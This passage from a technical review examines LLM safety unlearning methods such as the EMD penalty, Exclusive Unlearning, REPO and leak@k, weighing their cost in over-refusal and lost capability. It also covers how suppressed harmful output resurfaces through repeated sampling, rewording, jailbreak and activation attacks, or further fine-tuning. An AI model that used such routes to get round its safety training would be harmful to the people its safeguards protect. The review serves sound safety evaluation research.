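Early in training, the EMD and NLCL models hardly over-refused, but they weren't very safe either. As they became safer, they refused more harmless prompts. STL followed the same trend, and Lu and colleagues report that all the points lie along the same curve. They give no numerical refusal rates, so it is hard to judge how much the models over-refuse.

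They conclude that safe answers in the data are not "the reason for over-alignment", their term for over-refusal. The experiment shows that over-refusal can occur without such answers, at least if the Alpaca examples contain no refusals, but it doesn't show that safe answers never cause it. Without its safe answers, STL would be plain fine-tuning on Alpaca, which produces a model that readily answers toxic prompts and probably harmless ones too. The safe answers are therefore the most likely cause of over-refusal in the STL models, even though a penalty on harmful responses can also cause it.

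The shared curve suggests that equally safe models over-refuse equally. If so, refusals in the data add no over-refusal beyond what comes with the extra safety, and a different loss would not reduce over-refusal at the same level of safety. However, the curve is weak evidence for exact equality. With 250 prompts, a refusal rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the comparison could miss modest differences between the methods.

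One explanation that fits all three methods is that their training data contain few harmless prompts with words like "kill". The model learns not to comply with toxic prompts and to answer ordinary ones, but it can separate the two groups by vocabulary, without learning to identify the user's intent. Yao and colleagues encountered a similar shortcut when their harmful and ordinary examples had different formats.

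The earth mover's distance does not protect against this, because it measures similarity between tokens in the response, while the shortcut depends on words in the prompt.

### Adding harmless prompts that contain toxic words

Lu and colleagues suspected the same shortcut and tried to remove it. They extracted toxic words from their 1,000 toxic prompts and created five harmless prompts for each word, 3,335 in total. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model that they say had no safety training, wrote the answers and refused almost none of the prompts. They added these prompts and answers to the training data for Llama 7b.

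By the DeBERTa harmfulness score, neither EMD nor NLCL made the model as safe as it had been without the new examples. When the penalty weight was raised to compensate, the model began giving answers that weren't in English, which had not been seen in earlier experiments. These answers became more common as the weight increased.

They therefore measure lost language ability by whether non-English answers appear. They give no percentage in the text and no AlpacaEval score for this model, so the size of the loss is unclear. They also don't report whether the new examples reduced over-refusal, which was the purpose of the experiment.

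Lu and colleagues suggest that the AI-written examples damaged the model, and link this to earlier work on model collapse, in which training on AI-generated text degrades a model. That explanation seems doubtful, because plain fine-tuning on six times as many Alpaca answers, which were also AI-written, caused no such problem. Model collapse also usually involves models learning from their own output over several generations, whereas here one model learnt from another in a single round.

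The penalty weight is a more obvious possible cause, because the non-English answers appeared only after it was increased. Either penalty could make a model stop writing fluent English if it penalizes the recorded responses strongly enough.

The new examples may also have made the two parts of the loss conflict. They reward helpful answers to prompts that contain toxic words, while the penalty discourages such answers when the prompt itself is toxic. If the model can't yet distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the examples weaken the penalty, which would explain the loss of safety. The examples also discourage refusals, because they pair thousands of similar prompts with direct answers. A stronger penalty then leaves little for the model to produce except unrelated text. This is a conjecture, but it accounts for both results without assuming that AI-written text is harmful in itself.

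Two more training runs would distinguish between these explanations. The first would use the higher penalty weight without the new examples. If non-English answers still appeared, the higher weight alone would be enough to cause them. The second would keep the higher weight and add 3,335 examples of Mixtral answering ordinary prompts without toxic words. If the text degraded only with the toxic-word prompts, the conflict would be the better explanation.

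### Keeping one domain and forgetting the rest

*Exclusive Unlearning* accepts a far larger loss of capability in exchange for broad safety. The domain to keep is either medicine or mathematics, and training minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_\theta}[\log Q_\theta(x)] + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}[-\log Q_\theta(x)].$$

The first term is the negative entropy of the model's own text, so minimising it flattens the next-token distribution on text the model tends to write. The second is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on examples from the chosen domain.

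The updates from plain gradient ascent on the model's own unfiltered samples would cancel out on average, so the code needs to maximise the entropy directly at each position or otherwise account for how the samples depend on the weights.

The experiments used four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The safety test combined harmful questions with 20 jailbreak prompts, which use tricks such as role-play to get round a model's safeguards. In the medical version, the rate of harmful responses to these prompts fell from 10–53% to at most 0.3%.

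In medicine, the penalty had very little effect on response quality. GPT-5 rated free-form answers to medical questions on four five-point scales, and the average ratings differed by at most 0.06 from those of models fine-tuned on the medical data alone. The effect was almost as small in mathematics, although Llama 3.2 3B solved 60.4% of the school-level problems in GSM8K with the penalty, compared with 66.3% after fine-tuning alone.

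Performance fell sharply outside the chosen domain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the medical version. It compares the full method with fine-tuning alone in the medical column and with the original model in the others. Guessing would score 50% on PIQA and 25% on MMLU.

| Model | Medical questions | PIQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.2 → 36.1 | 74.0 → 58.4 | 31.3 → 24.9 | 13.1 → 0.5 |
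| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0 → 44.7 | 75.8 → 60.7 | 39.3 → 29.8 | 18.5 → 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.7 → 35.4 | 74.8 → 63.1 | 34.5 → 24.0 | 42.7 → 1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.0 → 47.5 | 77.3 → 64.2 | 44.2 → 23.1 | 71.3 → 0.4 |

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, three of the four models fall to the level of guessing on MMLU, and none can still do school mathematics. The paper emphasises that general performance doesn't fall entirely to the level of guessing, which is true of PIQA. Some of the decline may come from the medical fine-tuning, but the paper gives no general scores for models that had only the fine-tuning.

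It also gives examples of what the models write about forgotten subjects. One begins "couldn In not hasn making challenging hours means". Users wouldn't see this, because a separate program replaces such text with a fixed refusal. The program generates 256 tokens, measures how widely the model spreads its probability at 32 random positions, and makes the replacement if the spread is wide enough.

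The model has therefore not learnt to write the refusal. This is a practical way to deal with nonsense output, but readers who don't know about it could easily misread the low rates of harmful output.

*Exclusive Unlearning* does not test for over-refusal, but its method is meant to make a model refuse even harmless requests outside its domain. The model does not always refuse them, and in one case it still responded to a request for an apology email to a customer. Such a model could suit a narrow medical service, which is the use the paper recommends, but it would make a poor general assistant.

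Both this study and the tests of the EMD penalty use PIQA, but we can't rank the two methods by their scores. The starting models differ, and one method is designed to preserve general ability while the other is designed to sacrifice it.

### Abusive language and dangerous knowledge

The cost of unlearning also depends on what the model is supposed to lose. Atil and colleagues used separate objectives for abusive language and hazardous knowledge, and measured general knowledge with MMLU in both cases. For abusive language, they trained a simple linear classifier at each of nine layers to tell toxic text from harmless text. They then minimised

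$$\sum_{i \in I} (h_i \cdot w_i)^2,$$

where $I$ is the set of layers, $h_i$ is the model's internal representation of a toxic text at layer $i$, taken at the last token, and $w_i$ is the direction that the classifier associates with toxicity. The loss is zero when each representation is at right angles to that direction. A retain term kept the representations of Wikipedia text close in direction to those of the original model.

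They combined the two results into one score:

$$S = (1 - \text{toxicity}) \times \frac{\text{MMLU} - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The second factor is zero for a model that only guesses. The table compares their objective with RMU, a method designed to remove hazardous knowledge:

| Model | Original | RMU | Toxicity objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
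| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The toxicity objective scores best on every model, but the improvement is small on all except Llama. The score can also rise while a model loses knowledge. For example, if toxicity falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the knowledge factor from 0.55 to 0.45, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.36. Atil and colleagues describe the loss of general knowledge as limited, but they don't test response quality, coherence or over-refusal.

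The effect on Llama 3.1 8B depended heavily on the objective. The toxicity objective gave the model its highest score, but the version designed for hazardous knowledge scored 0.00 on a similar formula that replaces low toxicity with forgetting. That score almost certainly means that MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

It's less clear that abusive language and knowledge need different kinds of objective, as Atil and colleagues argue they do. RMU normally acts on a single layer, while their toxicity objective acts on nine. When they applied the toxicity objective to only one or two layers of Llama, toxicity stayed close to its original level. The number of layers might therefore explain much of the difference, and a knowledge objective spread over nine layers would be a fairer comparison.

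The harmful responses used for the EMD penalty include hateful text and dangerous instructions, but none of the capability tests covers hazardous knowledge. A model could therefore keep its scores on these tests whether the penalty removed that knowledge or only stopped the model from outputting it.

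## Does the suppression last under sampling, rewording and further training?

The safety counts for the EMD penalty come from one response per prompt, generated by a model immediately after training. People repeat and reword their requests, and developers often train a finished model further. Lu and colleagues report no tests of repeated sampling, rewording or further training. The available evidence is about other losses, and most of it covers forgetting facts.

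### What a single response can miss

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step and so gives the same response every time. It shows only which token ranks first, but a distribution-level penalty is supposed to change every token's probability.

In the earlier example about getting money quickly, two training steps with the surrogate penalty left "sorry" with a probability of 0.771, "rob" with 0.131 and "steal" with 0.036. Greedy decoding would open with "sorry" every time. Sampling would open with "rob" or "steal" in about one response in six, and ten samples would include at least one such opening 84% of the time.

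If a response has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A response with a probability of 1% therefore appears at least once in 100 samples with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Lu and colleagues don't state in their main text how they decoded responses. If they used greedy decoding, their counts don't measure less likely responses. Even if they sampled, one response per prompt doesn't show how often each prompt gets a harmful response. Llama 7b, trained with EMD on 100 harmful responses, gave 5 flagged responses to 518 prompts. That could happen if five prompts always got a harmful response and the rest never did, and further sampling would then find no new ones. But it could also happen if every prompt had a 1% chance of a harmful response. In that case, sampling each prompt 100 times would produce at least one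 harmful response for about 330 of the 518 prompts.

### Putting a limit on the leak rate

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, introduced a formal way to test a model's whole output distribution. They sample $n$ answers to a prompt, score each for leaked content, and calculate an upper limit on the leak rate that holds with a chosen confidence $1 - \alpha$.

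For a yes-or-no score, they use the Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard bound for proportions. If none of the $n$ samples leaks, it simplifies to

$$1 - \alpha^{1/n}.$$

With their usual settings of 1,024 samples and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is 0.45%. So even 1,024 clean answers can't rule out a leak in every 220 or so. For graded scores, such as the overlap with a correct answer, they use a more general bound that adds

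$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

to the observed share of answers above a threshold. With the same settings this adds 4.7 percentage points, which is too loose for rare events. A test of harmful responses would do better with a yes-or-no label.

They applied the first bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leak rate was above 10%. With 1,024 samples, an upper limit of 10% corresponds to an observed rate of about 8%, so the model leaked the answers to these questions fairly often.

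They also tested gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus fine-tuning on a retain set), RMU and NPO on questions about TOFU's invented authors. On a single question, methods with the same greedy score could have very different spreads of sampled scores. For gradient ascent and gradient difference, the average sampled score matched the greedy score, so greedy decoding reflected the typical answer but not the variation around it. However, the scores measure word overlap, so an answer can score well by repeating most of the expected sentence even if it gets the fact wrong.

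Scholten and colleagues also tested harmful responses, using 100 harmful requests and three models that had not gone through unlearning. Average toxicity was higher under sampling than under greedy decoding for all three. Greedy decoding can therefore underestimate harm, but the test did not measure how much harm remains after training with an unlearning loss.

The proposed remedy adds a term to NPO that lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution on the forget set. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so a safe greedy answer is better evidence that sampled answers are safe too. The EMD surrogate has a similar side effect because it also favors concentrated probability.

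### Leak@k and the problem of lucky guesses

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, ask what a persistent user would find. Their measure is the expected score of the worst of $k$ answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

where $S_j$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much answer $j$ reveals. With a yes-or-no score, this is the chance of at least one leak. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers per question, count the $c$ that leak, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain a leak:

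$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 of the 200 answers leak, leak@10 is 9.8%. This estimate varies less than one based on a single group of ten, because it uses all 200 answers.

On TOFU, they made Llama 3.2 1B forget 20 authors and used a separate language model to check whether each answer implied the correct one. The last column gives the average score on questions about the other authors, where higher is better:

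| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 | Authors to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with the entropy term | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
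| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the retrained model, which was never trained on the forgotten authors, still answered 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 tries, so those answers must have been guesses. In another test, about news articles, one question was which bus route would replace route 666, and a retrained model gave the right number, 669, in one of 64 samples.

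The retrained model is therefore the fairer standard for judging data removal. NPO exceeds it by 0.04 with one sample and by 0.12 with 128, so repeated sampling reveals a larger gap. BLUR-NPO stays below the retrained model throughout. The entropy term, which Scholten and colleagues had found promising, made NPO slightly worse here.

For harmful responses, the raw leak@k, with no correction for guessing, would be the right figure to report, because a dangerous instruction is equally dangerous whether the model memorised it or put it together from harmless knowledge.

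The results also depend heavily on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With $p = 0.2$, that group is often a single token, and leakage on TOFU hardly grew with more samples, even at a high temperature, whereas it grew quickly with $p = 1$. A company that runs its own model can use a low $p$ to cut off unlikely tokens, but it can't impose that setting on people who have the weights.

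Leak@k, like other measures that only detect unwanted content, can give a good score to a model that writes gibberish. On WMDP's questions about biological hazards, NPO's written answers were gibberish and showed no leakage however many samples Reisizadeh and colleagues drew.

RULE, their own method, samples from the model after each round of unlearning and adds the leaking answers to the forget set. On TOFU, it reduced leak@128 for gradient difference from 0.835 to 0.041 without harming performance on the authors to be kept. On the news articles, it reduced leak@128 for NPO only from 0.94 to 0.68, and the score on articles to keep fell from 0.30 to 0.20. TOFU is a favourable test because RULE trains on the evaluation questions. Rewording can undo such gains. Peleg and colleagues found that NPO models revealed nearly every fact under at least one new wording.

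### Harmless training can bring content back

Further training can restore forgotten content even when the new data don't contain it, an effect known as benign relearning. Earlier work attributed this to the new data sharing a topic with the forgotten content. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence form matters more.

They trained Llama 2 7B to forget ten of TOFU's authors, using gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB, another unlearning method. The test questions all gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. Before the test, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets:

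- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born
- questions in the same form that ask for the names of different authors

The second set restored the forgotten names more effectively with all three methods. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set brought names back within a few updates, while the first set restored none, even though its questions and answers contain the names the model had to forget.

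To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the author is...") and keywords (the name itself). Unlearning raised the loss much more on the template than on the keywords. The template occurs in many of the forgotten answers, so the updates against it add up, while each name occurs in only a few. The model had mostly lost the template, and once harmless examples restored it, the model could produce the name again.

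Sentence form probably doesn't fully explain the recovery. In a test on Harry Potter, training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text led to about as much recovery as training on passages about the character. Yoon and colleagues point out that the filler and the passages were about equally similar to the forgotten text (scores of 0.18 and 0.19), but that score counts single-character edits and is a poor measure of grammatical similarity. Some of the recovery may come from further training repairing damage to the model's general ability to write.

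Their remedy is to have GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set so that they no longer share a template. Gradient ascent then suppressed templates and keywords about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning, questions of the same form no longer recovered any names. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, so it kept more of its other knowledge. Its average score on the authors it was meant to remember was 0.31, compared with 0.16 when the original forget set was used.

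Yoon and colleagues also tried methods that teach a refusal, including DPO. These suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent and NPO did, but the names returned almost completely within a few steps of further training. A refusal target isn't always this fragile. JensUn also uses one, and its forgetting lasted when Singh and colleagues ran the unlearning for long enough.

### Erasing the features behind toxic text

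Benign relearning suggests that a model can stop producing something while keeping most of what it needs to produce it. One response is to target the model's internal representations during training. These are the vectors it computes for each token as it makes a prediction. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REPO.

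REPO needs a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of each prompt. A small network, the discriminator, reads the representation of each token in the model's last layer and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from. The language model trains to make that impossible. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}$ is the discriminator's error, the discriminator minimises it, while the language model minimises

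$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dom}}.$$

The retain term is the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the original model on non-toxic text, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between this term and the rest of the loss. The logits are a linear function of the last layer's representations, so if toxic and non-toxic continuations produce the same representations, they also produce the same next-token distributions. The model is then no more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic continuation than after a non-toxic one.

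DPO and NPO act only on the probabilities of written responses. To compare durability, Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned each finished model on either 10 toxic or 1,000 non-toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw out abusive language, as scored from 0 to 1 by an automated classifier:

| Model | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 non-toxic examples |
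|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| | DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
| | NPO | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |
| | DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| | NPO | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 |

On GPT-2 Medium, further training on ten toxic examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement, 46% of DPO's and 52% of NPO's. Training on non-toxic examples (benign relearning) did little damage to any of them in this test. On Gemma, NPO had barely worked even before further training, so DPO is the only useful comparison. DPO's two figures after further training on Gemma are identical, as they are on a second benchmark, which may be a copying error.

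REPO also held up better than DPO against most deliberate attacks. Adversarial prompts raised DPO's toxicity on GPT-2 Medium to 0.660, above the original model's, and left REPO's at 0.208. But an attack on the model's internal activations raised REPO's toxicity to 0.308, about the same as DPO's 0.315.

Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's durability to removing features instead of suppressing outputs. They looked at neurons aligned with a "toxic direction" identified in the original model with a linear classifier. REPO changed the activity of the most aligned neurons far more than DPO or NPO did. This fits their view that losses on outputs leave much of the underlying mechanism in place.

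Acting on representations does not by itself make unlearning durable. RMU and Circuit Breakers, which both act on representations, were less durable than DPO on GPT-2 Medium. After ten toxic examples, the Circuit Breakers model scored 0.678, worse than before unlearning. REPO also changed the weights more than the other methods did, which could explain some of its durability.

REPO also probably doesn't remove the features completely. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 0.240 with a one-layer discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one. The larger discriminator evidently detected something the smaller one missed, so an even larger one might detect more. The discriminator also reads only the last layer, so the loss doesn't directly require removing the features from earlier layers.

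### What to expect from the EMD penalty

None of the tests above included the EMD penalty. Lu and colleagues tested it on 518 prompts that differ from the training prompts, which gives some evidence that its effect holds for new requests. But they didn't reword a single request in several ways to see whether any version still produced harmful output.

The loss gives some reason to expect harmful responses to survive at low probability. Once a harmful token has a small probability $q$, both versions of the penalty push it down with a strength roughly proportional to $q$. In a simple case with one alternative token and freely adjustable logits, $1/q$ then grows at a steady rate, so cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 10% to 1%. This difference in probability would not show up under greedy decoding, but it would matter when drawing 100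 samples. Unlikelihood training has the same weakness.

The penalty also acts only at positions inside recorded harmful responses. If the recorded response to the lock prompt is "Use a pin", training adjusts the distribution after the prompt, after "Use" and after "Use a". It doesn't directly adjust the distribution after "Well" or "First", so if a sampled response opens with either word, any protection from there on must carry over from other prompts and responses through the shared weights. The token embeddings help with an opening close to "Use", but they don't capture when a differently built sentence gives the same advice. Li and colleagues found that NPO moved probability into rephrasings of this kind.

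Reisizadeh and colleagues show that once a model has sampled the first token of a forgotten answer, it often becomes confident about the rest. The EMD penalty should have an advantage here because it acts within the response and weakens the model's confidence in later tokens too, at least when the output follows the recorded wording.

Predictions about further training are less certain. Like DPO and NPO, the penalty is an output-level loss. It constrains only the model's next-token distribution, so it doesn't require toxic features to disappear. The rise in over-refusal suggests that the models still react strongly to toxic words. But Lu and colleagues train on 20,000 ordinary answers at the same time, and these share many phrases with harmful answers, such as the openings of step-by-step instructions. The model therefore can't simply suppress those phrases, which should make it less vulnerable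 to the relearning that Yoon and colleagues describe.

Further training on ordinary instruction data is a more direct danger. Lu and colleagues obtained their harmful responses from a model fine-tuned only on such data, so this data can teach a base model to comply with toxic prompts. It is unclear whether it would have the same effect after training with the penalty. More Alpaca examples might change little, since the model already fits them well, but unfamiliar data would cause larger updates, and there would be no penalty to oppose a return to harmful answers.
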